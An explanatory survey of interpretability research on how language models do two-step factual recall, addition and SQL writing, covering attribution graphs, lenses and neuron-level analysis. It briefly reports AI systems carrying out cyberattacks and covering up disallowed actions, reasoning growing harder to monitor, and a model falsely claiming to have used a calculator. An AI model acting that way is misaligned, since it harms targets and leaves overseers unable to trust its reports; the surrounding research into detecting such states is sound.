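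It is less certain that the gain comes from the choice of variables rather than the method of swapping. Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the causal variables and on other parts of the activations. With Chinese names, the probe on the causal variables did much better (0.81 compared with 0.54). When they rewrote the indirect-object prompt as a story with a question, it did worse (0.67 compared with 0.75). Value probing also varied, scoring 0.78 for the new currency symbol but 0.61 for the Chinese names.

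The price questions in this study ran from 0 to 20, so comparing numbers as text no longer works reliably. With evenly spread prices, a program that compared them this way would answer only about three quarters of the questions correctly. Llama-3 answered 96% of the original prompts correctly, so it is very unlikely to be using that shortcut, but this doesn't tell us which method Alpaca uses. The wider range of prices was enough to show this without the swaps.

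Huang and colleagues also noticed that the model might skip the check on one bound once the other has failed. This shortcut, as they call it, never changes the answer, because a price that fails either check is outside the range.

The method needs a known mechanism and prompts that the model answers correctly, and each prediction takes several runs of the model. On MMLU, the program covers only how the model selects a listed option, not how it works out the answer to a law or algebra question, and the gain there was small. More importantly, the prediction's reliability depends on the program's. The original indirect-object prompts explicitly called for the unrepeated name, but picking that name is a shortcut in ordinary English, so a wrong answer produced this way could pass the check.

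## Two-step factual questions: looking inside frontier models

The tests on Alpaca and Llama-3 began with a program that researchers had written. With frontier models, the most capable models of their time, researchers more often take a single question and trace how the model answers it. A well-known example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The intended algorithm first finds the state (Texas), then its capital (Austin). A shortcut would link Dallas directly to Austin, because the two names often appear together in text.

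Both routes give the right answer for Dallas, but they could give different answers for a small Texan town that few texts mention alongside Austin. A two-step model can still answer correctly if it has learned that the town is in Texas, while a model that relies on direct links would have no reliable link between the town and Austin to use.

If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers, an evaluator can at least read the first step. If the model answers immediately, any reasoning happens in its activations.

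### Hidden reasoning in 2024

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang et al. (2024) looked for two-step reasoning inside three LLaMA-2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They wrote 45,595 prompts of 52 kinds. In one, the model has to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", and the intermediate answer is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first step, they read the models' intermediate layers with the logit lens, which converts a vector from partway through the model into token scores as if it were the final vector. If the model identifies the singer, "Stevie" should score higher when the song is "Superstition" than when the song is by someone else. To test the second step, they checked whether strengthening the model's internal representation of Stevie Wonder moved its answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him.

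For some kinds of question, more than 80% of prompts showed evidence of the two-step route. But on average, the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Larger models did better on that step but not on the second.

These prompts could still include pairs like Dallas and Austin, which a model might have linked directly in training. In a second paper that year, Yang et al. built a test set called SOCRATES that leaves out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text, and questions a model could answer by guessing. They scored a two-step question only when the model had answered the question about each single fact correctly, so a wrong answer meant the model had failed to combine the facts.

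The best models answered about 80% of these questions correctly when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year, as in the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Models did much better when they could write out the steps.

A high score on this test is good evidence of two-step reasoning, and the test requires no access to activations. Its main weakness is that nobody outside the company can be sure a model never saw a given pair together, because companies rarely publish their training data. The scores are also out of date. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

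Biran et al. (2024) suggested in *Hopping Too Late* that a model may find the intermediate answer too late, when the remaining layers can no longer carry out the second step. When a model failed a question, they copied vectors from later layers back into earlier ones and let the model continue. In up to 66% of these cases, at least one copy produced the right answer. They could try many copies per question, so some successes may be luck. If the explanation is right, a model can answer wrongly even though it has both facts and a working second step, which is another case of competence without performance.

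### How an attribution graph works

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on its interpretability research website, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that showed how to trace the way a commercial model reaches an answer. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that contributed to one answer.

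Individual neurons in a language model often seem to respond to several unrelated things, so a graph of neurons would be hard to read. The researchers therefore worked with features, patterns of activity that each have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". They proceeded in five stages:

1. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the dictionary had 30 million features.
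2. They ran one prompt through the model with this replacement in place. They held the attention patterns at the values from the original run and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce, so the output matched the original exactly.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
4. They removed the weak contributions and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.
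5. They went back to the original model and changed the features' activity to check whether the graph predicted the effects.

The third stage is possible because, once the attention patterns are fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum. The contribution from one feature to another is

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 6 units from "Texas" features, 3 from features that promote capitals in general, 2 directly from "Dallas" features and 1 from error terms. Half of the 12 units come from "Texas" features, and a sixth come directly from "Dallas" features. The numbers are invented, but the groups resemble those in Anthropic's graph.

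### Texas swapped for California

In the real graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and the words "capital" and "state" activated features that promote the name of a capital. Both groups then helped activate features that promote "Austin". This two-step route is the intended algorithm, but the graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two routes operated together.

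To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and put in their place "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia led it to answer "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire led it to answer "Constantinople". When the new place was not a US state, the researchers sometimes had to make its features unusually active before the answer changed.

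If the model had relied only on the shortcut, it would still have answered "Austin" after the swap, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The experiment could therefore have refuted the two-step account. General damage to the model would not easily explain the result either, because the answer became the capital of whichever place was inserted. The swaps that needed unusually strong activity are weaker evidence, since such activity may never occur on ordinary prompts.

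A successful swap shows that the two-step route can outweigh the shortcut, but the shortcut may still be active. In the invented example, removing the "Texas" features takes away 6 units but leaves the 2 that come directly from "Dallas". The half-trained modular addition network similarly combined memorised answers with a general algorithm.

An evaluator may therefore be unable to classify the model's method as either the intended algorithm or a shortcut, even for one prompt. It is more useful to ask whether the two-step route is enough by itself to produce the answer. The Sacramento result suggests that it is, since the direct link from Dallas favoured a different answer. But this result covers only one question about a well-known state, and the relative strength of the two routes could be different for a town that rarely appears in the model's training data.

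### How often the method gives insight

Anthropic's researchers reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases, which also include a graph for addition, are ones where the method worked. The researchers say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

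The other three quarters are mostly cases without a clear explanation, not cases where the graph was shown to be wrong. Still, the published examples may make the model's reasoning look tidier than it usually is, because a question the model answers through a few clean steps is more likely to give a readable graph than one it answers through hundreds of weak associations.

Some parts of the computation are missing from every graph of this kind:

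- **Attention.** The graph includes what information the attention heads move, but takes as given where they look. This leaves out a central step in tasks such as identifying the indirect object, where the main question was why the name movers attended to "Mary".
- **Errors.** The error terms have no interpretation. If much of an answer's support comes from them, the graph leaves the answer largely unexplained.
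- **The replacement's own methods.** The transcoder learns to match the MLPs' outputs, and it could do so by a different route from theirs. This is why the final interventions on the original model are essential.

The error terms can be large. For an 18-layer model that the researchers used for development, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original model's only about half the time when they ran it without error terms or fixed attention patterns.

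### Reading intermediate answers with the Jacobian lens

An evaluator may not need a whole graph just to check whether the model represents "Texas" between reading the question and answering it. The logit lens takes little compute, but it assumes that intermediate layers represent words the same way the final layer does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which drops this assumption.

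A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when there is a small change in each number of another. In this case, it records how a change in an intermediate layer would affect the model's final vectors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages these tables over a large number of token positions, which gives one fixed table for each layer. Leaving out rescaling steps, the two lenses compare as follows:

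logit lens: scores = *U* *h*(ℓ)

J-lens: scores = *U* *J*(ℓ) *h*(ℓ)

Here *h*(ℓ) is the vector at layer ℓ, *J*(ℓ) is the average Jacobian, and *U* is the table that turns final vectors into token scores.

For example, suppose vectors have only two numbers, and in the final layer the first raises the score of "river" and the second raises the score of "Texas". Suppose the later layers move the first number into the second position. The logit lens then decodes an intermediate vector of (2, 0) as "river". The J-lens first converts the vector to (0, 2), which correctly gives "Texas".

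Gurnee et al. conclude that Claude has a small, privileged set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The name "global workspace" comes from a cognitive science theory in which a limited amount of information becomes available to many mental processes at once. If this is right, an intermediate answer such as "Texas" should be readable when the model reasons with it, while a direct association between Dallas and Austin could work without "Texas".

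It is less safe to infer from "Texas" in the readout that the model used it. "Texas" might appear for any prompt that mentions Dallas, even if the question is about the city's population. An evaluator could compare the original Dallas prompt with prompts like that one but, as with a probe, would still need an intervention to show that the model used "Texas". Averaging is another limitation, because the lens shows what a vector tends to make the model say across many texts, which may differ from its effect on the prompt at hand. Barez and colleagues therefore describe the method as decoding "computational dispositions".

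In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented an improved version, the J++ lens. They had found that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. The J++ lens therefore sorts each layer's activations into clusters and fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster. It combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also calculates the Jacobians with a modified backward pass, borrowed from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out spurious tokens.

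In the researchers' tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. If it holds up, an evaluator should be cautious about negative results from the original J-lens, because a missing "Texas" might be due to noise in the lens.

### Whether a full explanation is within reach

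Researchers use lenses to answer a narrower question than they do with attribution graphs, and Anthropic's research has moved towards narrower questions. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the interpretability team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

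Lindsey gives several reasons. Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. The team also worries that outputs and written reasoning will reveal fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning internally. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

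These reasons are about urgency, so the shift does not show that full reverse engineering is impossible. But tools that detect particular internal states will probably arrive before complete descriptions of a frontier model's algorithms.

Seven weeks earlier, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* had argued, far more optimistically, that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, without first translating them into learned features. Nick Cammarata, who wrote the paper and works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, had earlier helped establish the opposite view. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, which appear in both.

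He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single thing.

If he is right, researchers could build something like an attribution graph from neurons, without a transcoder or its errors. He also expects the work to get easier as it goes on, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword.

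The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more specific evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, or experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate the neuron. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

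Random text is an easy comparison because a randomly chosen passage will rarely be about, for example, Colorado. In a harder test, using the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles.

### Critics of the neuron claim

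Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The choice of definition also complicates comparisons with earlier work. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Sampling error would be only about four percentage points either way, so most of the uncertainty comes from what counts as one meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the work but warns that the 1.7% and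 90% figures are not directly comparable.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) questions how far the approach scales. It measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models must keep to limit the increase in its loss to 2.9%. In every family of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of the total.

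| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The group also points out that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out an expert that is active for every token. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule.

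These counts are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately. But they show how much can remain unexplained after every neuron has a label. An evaluator might know which neurons respond to Texas and still not know how the activity of 286,000 neurons on one token leads to "Austin". Most of those neurons may be irrelevant to the capital, but finding out which ones requires interventions.

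According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, because its role can depend on which other neurons are active. The indirect-object circuit had the same weakness. Strong activations may be enough to explain how a model usually answers a question about capitals, but a rare shortcut could depend on the weak activations that the sparsity test discards.

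### What outsiders can check

Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot compute an attribution graph or a J-lens readout, because both require the model's activations and weights. They can still ask two-step questions, tell the model not to write out its reasoning, and compare its accuracy on famous and obscure towns. But some models may reason in text that the user never sees, in which case the test would not show whether the steps took place in the activations.

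Outsiders can repeat the internal experiments on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. Ayonrinde and Lindsey have released the code for the J++ lens, the fitted lenses and an interactive demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. In May 2025, Anthropic also released tools for making attribution graphs of small open models. Outsiders can use these releases to check whether a method works, but the results may not carry over to a closed model. He et al. found circuits of different sizes even among copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed.

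Claims about Claude's internal computation therefore depend largely on Anthropic's own reports, but outsiders can test some of the predictions that follow from them. For example, if Claude finds the state first, it should name the right capital for any obscure town whose state it can identify. Correct answers would support a general two-step method without ruling out other explanations, and failures would be evidence against it.

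Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a plan for legislation under which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. They would assess safety practices and risk controls, which would not necessarily include experiments on activations. To check the Dallas result independently, an evaluator would need permission to choose new prompts, run the swaps and publish failures as well as successes.

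## Ordinary addition: language models that add by unfamiliar methods

For ordinary addition, the obvious intended algorithm is the one children learn at school. They write one number under the other, add each column from the right, and carry a one whenever a column adds up to ten or more. This method works for numbers of any length. For 36 + 59, the right-hand column gives 15, so a pupil writes 5 and carries 1. The left-hand column gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 95.

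Many language models can't start this way. Llama 3, for example, has a single token for every whole number up to 999, so it receives 36 as one symbol and has no columns to add. Researchers have mostly studied sums in which both numbers and the answer fit in one token each, so the model has to answer without writing out any steps. The language models below date from 2021 to 2024, and current models may have different error rates.

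### Thousands of narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four open models: GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023), and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 (2024). The prompts covered the four basic arithmetic operations on numbers from 0 to 300. The smaller Llama model answered 97% of the addition prompts correctly, and GPT-J answered 23% correctly.

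They used activation patching to find which components matter in the smaller Llama model. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network compute the answer there. For addition, a circuit of six heads and the MLPs had a faithfulness of 97%.

The researchers then patched individual neurons in those later MLPs. High faithfulness required only about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%), or 3,200 in total for each operation. They plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and found that most neurons responded to a simple pattern. For example, one was active when the first number was below 50, and another when the answer was in the 250s. Others responded when the answer's middle digit was 6 or when the two numbers were identical. Many of these neurons also raised the logits of the answers that fitted their pattern.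 Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

Suppose three such neurons are active on 36 + 59. One adds a point to every answer from 80 to 110, one to every answer that ends in 5, and one to every answer that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The answers 85 and 105 get two points each, but 95 gets three and wins. No neuron has added the numbers, and none of the three rules is enough by itself. (The neurons in this example are invented, but all three kinds of rule are on the researchers' list.)

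A computer program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. A match required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron most and the prompts that fitted the rule, so the ablations are better evidence. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on prompts that didn't. They also used the rules to predict which neurons a particular prompt would need. In Pythia, removing 25 of the predicted neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while removing random neurons reduced it far less.

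Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia from training step 23,000, the earliest copy with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The rules accumulated gradually, and the model depended on them throughout. So they do not seem to have replaced an earlier method, unlike the general algorithm in the modular addition networks.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B again, along with Llama 3.1-8B, a slightly later version of the smaller Llama model. They tested the models on every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

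They started with how the models represent numbers. In GPT-J's activations, a number *a* has a position on a line, which grows with its size, and a position on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalised helix. It needs nine quantities:

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

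Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, as in the networks that learned modular addition. On the circle that repeats every ten numbers, consecutive numbers are 36° apart, so the number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Their sum, 540°, is the same direction as 180°, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. The number 195 has the same position as 95 on all four circles, but a different one on the line.

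To check that the models use this structure, the researchers replaced a real activation with the helix's approximation of it. For example, the model might receive 12 + 59 with the activation for 36 patched in at the first number. If the patch carries what the model needs, the logit for 95 should rise. In GPT-J, at the most effective layer, the real activation raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34 on average, and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. An approximation using the nine most prominent directions in the activations raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any data.

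Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the effect of patching them all, and 11 of the 28 MLPs accounted for 95%. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts correctly. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

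The second step is the most important and the least understood. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate that computation. A network that used the Pizza algorithm would probably also produce circles for the sum, so finding them doesn't show which algorithm the network used. The evidence for a helix of the sum is weaker in Llama, which may use other algorithms as well.

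### Errors that look like a forgotten carry

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly ten too low 46% of the time and ten too high 28% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers that were ten too low weren't especially common when the last digits add up to more than ten, as they should be if the model were forgetting to carry (as in 36 + 59 = 85).

Instead, they think the error arises in the third step. GPT-J's logits rise and fall every ten numbers, so 85 and 105 score nearly as well as 95. The logits also tend to decrease as the numbers get larger, which favours 85 over 105. Levy and Geva similarly observe that models' errors on numerical tasks are often spread across the digits of the answer instead of clustering around its value (*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, 2025).

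An examiner who saw only the outputs could also have rejected the explanation that the model forgot to carry, by counting which sums it got wrong. But an examiner who expected the model to use the method taught in school would have seen the wrong answers alone as a sign of it.

### One path for size and one for the last digit

Anthropic's researchers used the method from *Circuit Tracing* to make an attribution graph for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024). The graph had two main paths. One was imprecise, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other dealt only with last digits, and in it a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

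The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a table of memorised digit sums, but it was also active in contexts very different from written sums. In one text, the model had to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so the correct answer was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the model uses the feature to work out the last digit.

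When the researchers also asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph for this question contained the same two paths and no such procedure. According to the researchers, the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do them through a separate process. Its explanation therefore shows that it can describe the school method, but is not evidence that the model used that method.

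The swap in the journal example doesn't rule out carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a one. A better test on 36 + 59 would swap in digits that don't carry, such as 1 and 2. If the model used the school method, the carry would disappear and the answer would become 83. If it used two separate paths, the rough size would stay near 92 and the answer would become 93.

Mismatches also occur when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have used a calculator to find the cosine of 23,423. It had no calculator, and the graph suggested that it was guessing. But when it had to find the square root of 0.64, it claimed to have worked out the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it had. An evaluator can't tell whether an explanation is accurate from how convincing it sounds.

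### Whether the accounts conflict

The three accounts overlap considerably. A neuron that activates for sums ending in 5 could be responding to one part of the circle that repeats every ten numbers, and the feature for sums ending in 5 carries the same information.

| Information about the sum | Rules in neurons | Helix | Paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ends in 5 | neurons for a last digit | circle that repeats every 10 | features for last digits |
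| It is roughly 95 | neurons for a range of answers | line, and circle that repeats every 100 | features for approximate size |
| Its remainder when divided by 3 or 7 | neurons for that remainder | no matching circle | none in the published trace |

The first two rows describe one mechanism at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues describe single neurons, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the geometry of the activations those neurons take as input, and Anthropic's researchers describe groups of features. The first two studies have two models in common, so the difference between their descriptions of those models can't come from the choice of model.

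The last row may show a real disagreement. Nikankin and colleagues list rules for remainders that none of the four circles would represent directly, and they think wave-like features are only part of the mechanism. Either the helix is incomplete or the loose matching procedure found some rules that aren't there. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock might be one of several methods working together. They also found the helix less effective than the most prominent directions on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it does not capture everything the model represents about numbers.

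The studies also disagree about what to call the result. One says that models use no robust algorithm, and the other says that they use a definite one. Both descriptions apply to GPT-J, which makes the same errors whichever is used, so an evaluator learns little about the model's competence from the label.

### Solved, represented and used

In all this work, researchers may be tempted to conclude that a model follows their formula because they find the formula's intermediate quantities in its activations. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this inference on a small transformer by asking separately whether the model solves the task, whether it represents the formula's intermediate quantities, and whether it uses them to produce the answer.

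The task was to find one digit of a number written in another base. The model receives a number *N*, a base *B* and a position *D*, counted from the right starting at 0, and has to output

⌊*N* ÷ *B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*

where the brackets mean rounding down. In base 16, for example, 300 is 1 × 256 + 2 × 16 + 12, so its digits are 1, 2 and 12. For position 1, the formula divides 300 by 16 to get 18.75, rounds down to 18, and takes the remainder after dividing by 16, which is 2.

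Darade and Thorat trained three copies of a ten-layer transformer on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models had an average accuracy of 99.83% on combinations of numbers and bases that had not appeared in training.

The answer to the second question was also yes. They trained linear probes to predict each quantity in the formula, scoring them by R², the share of the variation a probe accounts for. At the token for *D*, the probes scored 1.00 for *B*^*D* and 0.96 for the quotient *N* ÷ *B*^*D*. Predicting the quotient directly from *N*, *B* and *D*, without the network, scored only 0.50. But the probes also did well on untrained networks, sometimes nearly as well as on trained ones, so part of their success did not come from the network learning the task.

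For the third question, the researchers examined what the output positions receive from the token for *D*, where the quotient was easiest to read. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced the information sent along this route with information from a donor prompt. For example, the right answer for 300 in base 16 at position 1 is 2. If the donor has 500 instead of 300, its quotient rounds down to 31 and its answer is 15. If the route carries the quotient, the replacement should therefore push the model's answer towards 15.

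| What differs in the donor prompt | Keeps the original answer | Switches to the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The number *N* | 100% | 0% |
| The base *B* | 100% | 0% |
| The position *D* | 0% | 99.84% |

The route carries the position but no information about the number or the base that affects the answer. The quotient can be read at that token, but the output positions don't get it from there. A search for a smaller circuit found that information about *N*, *B* and *D* mostly travels separately to the output positions. The smaller circuit used about 20% of the possible connections, counted layer by layer, and still scored 93.4%.

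The answer to the third question is therefore no for this route, but not necessarily for the whole network, which could still calculate a quotient at the output positions. Darade and Thorat did not work out how those positions combine the three inputs, so their result is more a reason to be cautious about probes than an explanation of how the network finds digits.

### Is an unfamiliar method a worse one?

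None of the language models appears to add as children do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for denying a system's competence on the ground that its strategy is not human-like. Addition illustrates their objection. Columns and carrying suit someone who writes digits on paper and can hold only a few in mind. There is no reason for a model that receives 36 as a single symbol to start with columns, and faulting it for not doing so would be judging how closely it resembles a pupil.

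Bias can affect the description of a model's method as well as the verdict on it. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their rules in terms people can recognise, and 9% of the important neurons matched none of these rules. They also expect that models that read numbers one digit at a time might use different methods.

A set of narrow rules can leave gaps. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 does not help when the answer is 4,000, whereas the school method works the same way in every column, so someone who can use it to add two-digit numbers can also add twenty-digit ones. For this reason, Nikankin and colleagues contrast the bag of heuristics they found with a true algorithm, which would be more robust. They suggest that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture.

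However, their own analysis of errors does not show such gaps within the range they tested. They compared 50 sums the model got right with 50 it got wrong, expecting fewer rules to apply to the wrong ones, but slightly more did. The two groups did differ in how much total support the rules gave to the right answer, but only by a small amount. A general algorithm doesn't guarantee correct answers either. If GPT-J uses the Clock, it still gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong.

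An evaluator can satisfy both views by asking on which inputs the method researchers found gives correct answers. This penalises a model for inputs where its method fails, but not for working differently from a person. For two numbers below 100, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran all 10,000 possible sums, so accuracy alone is enough to answer the question, as it was for modular addition.

Knowing the mechanism helps show where to look for errors in larger sums. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the path for last digits can cover every case with a table of 100 digit pairs. The path for size must be within about five of the right answer to choose between numbers ten apart. Suppose, for illustration, that its estimates were typically off by 3%. An error of 3 on a sum near 95 would be harmless, but an error of 15 on a sum near 500 would give the wrong tens digit. If the model relies on these two paths alone, we can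 make a testable prediction that its errors should mostly be multiples of ten and should become more common as the sums get larger.

GPT-J's results are compatible with a limited range. It scored 80.5% on sums of numbers below 100 and 23% on numbers up to 300. The larger numbers may not explain the whole drop, because the prompts also differed. Kantamneni and Tegmark added an instruction that improved the models' scores.

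Researchers have applied a stricter version of this test to small transformers trained only to add. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez found that a one-layer model used a separate stream of computation for each digit. They also found that the model had high loss on a rare kind of sum, and they could explain why from its algorithm. An average over random sums could easily have hidden this weakness. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) then set a standard that requires researchers to verify both the algorithm and the circuit, including on rare edge cases, and to know of no way the model can fail. They report that a small transformer for adding *n*-digit numbers met this standard.

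None of these studies has verified a general-purpose language model to that standard. The findings about Llama also cover only numbers up to 999, because longer numbers take more than one token and the model would need a way to combine the pieces. It might have one, and might even use the school method when it writes out its working. But a correct account of how it adds 36 and 59 is not evidence of whether it can add two twenty-digit numbers, or how it would do so.

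## Writing SQL queries: a pass-or-fail test of mechanism

Quirke and colleagues verified every part of a small addition model, which is far too much work for routine evaluation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) proposes a quicker check. An evaluator writes rules that any reliable method for the task must satisfy, tests them on a set of prompts by intervening on the model, and reports the share of prompts that pass. The proposal covers tasks with a well-defined intended algorithm, such as finding information in a supplied text, but not creative writing, where very different methods may be equally good.

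### The task and the two models

SQL is the standard language for querying databases, which store data in tables. A schema lists each table's column names. In one example, the request is "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", and the schema describes a table called "backup" with a column "website". The right query is SELECT website FROM backup. Since the request uses other words for both names, the intended algorithm is to find the matching names in the schema.

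Habibi and colleagues took their prompts from *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025), a synthetic dataset built for interpretability research. They fine-tuned two copies of TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model previously trained only on short stories. They included the schema in every training example for one copy and in none for the other, then tested both copies with and without schemas. In the table, an exact match means that the whole query is right, and field accuracy is the share of table and column names that are right.

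| Schemas in training | Schemas in the test | Exact match | Field accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The copy of the model that never saw a schema still got 93.5% of the names right. It produced correct SQL from the request alone 72.1% of the time, although Habibi and colleagues write that the synonyms ensure nobody could do this. Harrasse and colleagues, who built the dataset, drew all column names from a pool of 300 and all table names from a pool of 200. In the requests, they replaced 80% of the table names with synonyms but only 50% of the column names. A model can therefore copy about half of the column names directly from the request and memorise what the synonyms stand for, such as "date of birth" for a column called "birthday". This is a shortcut, because it fails on any database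 whose column names are not in the pool.

### Three rules and a worked example

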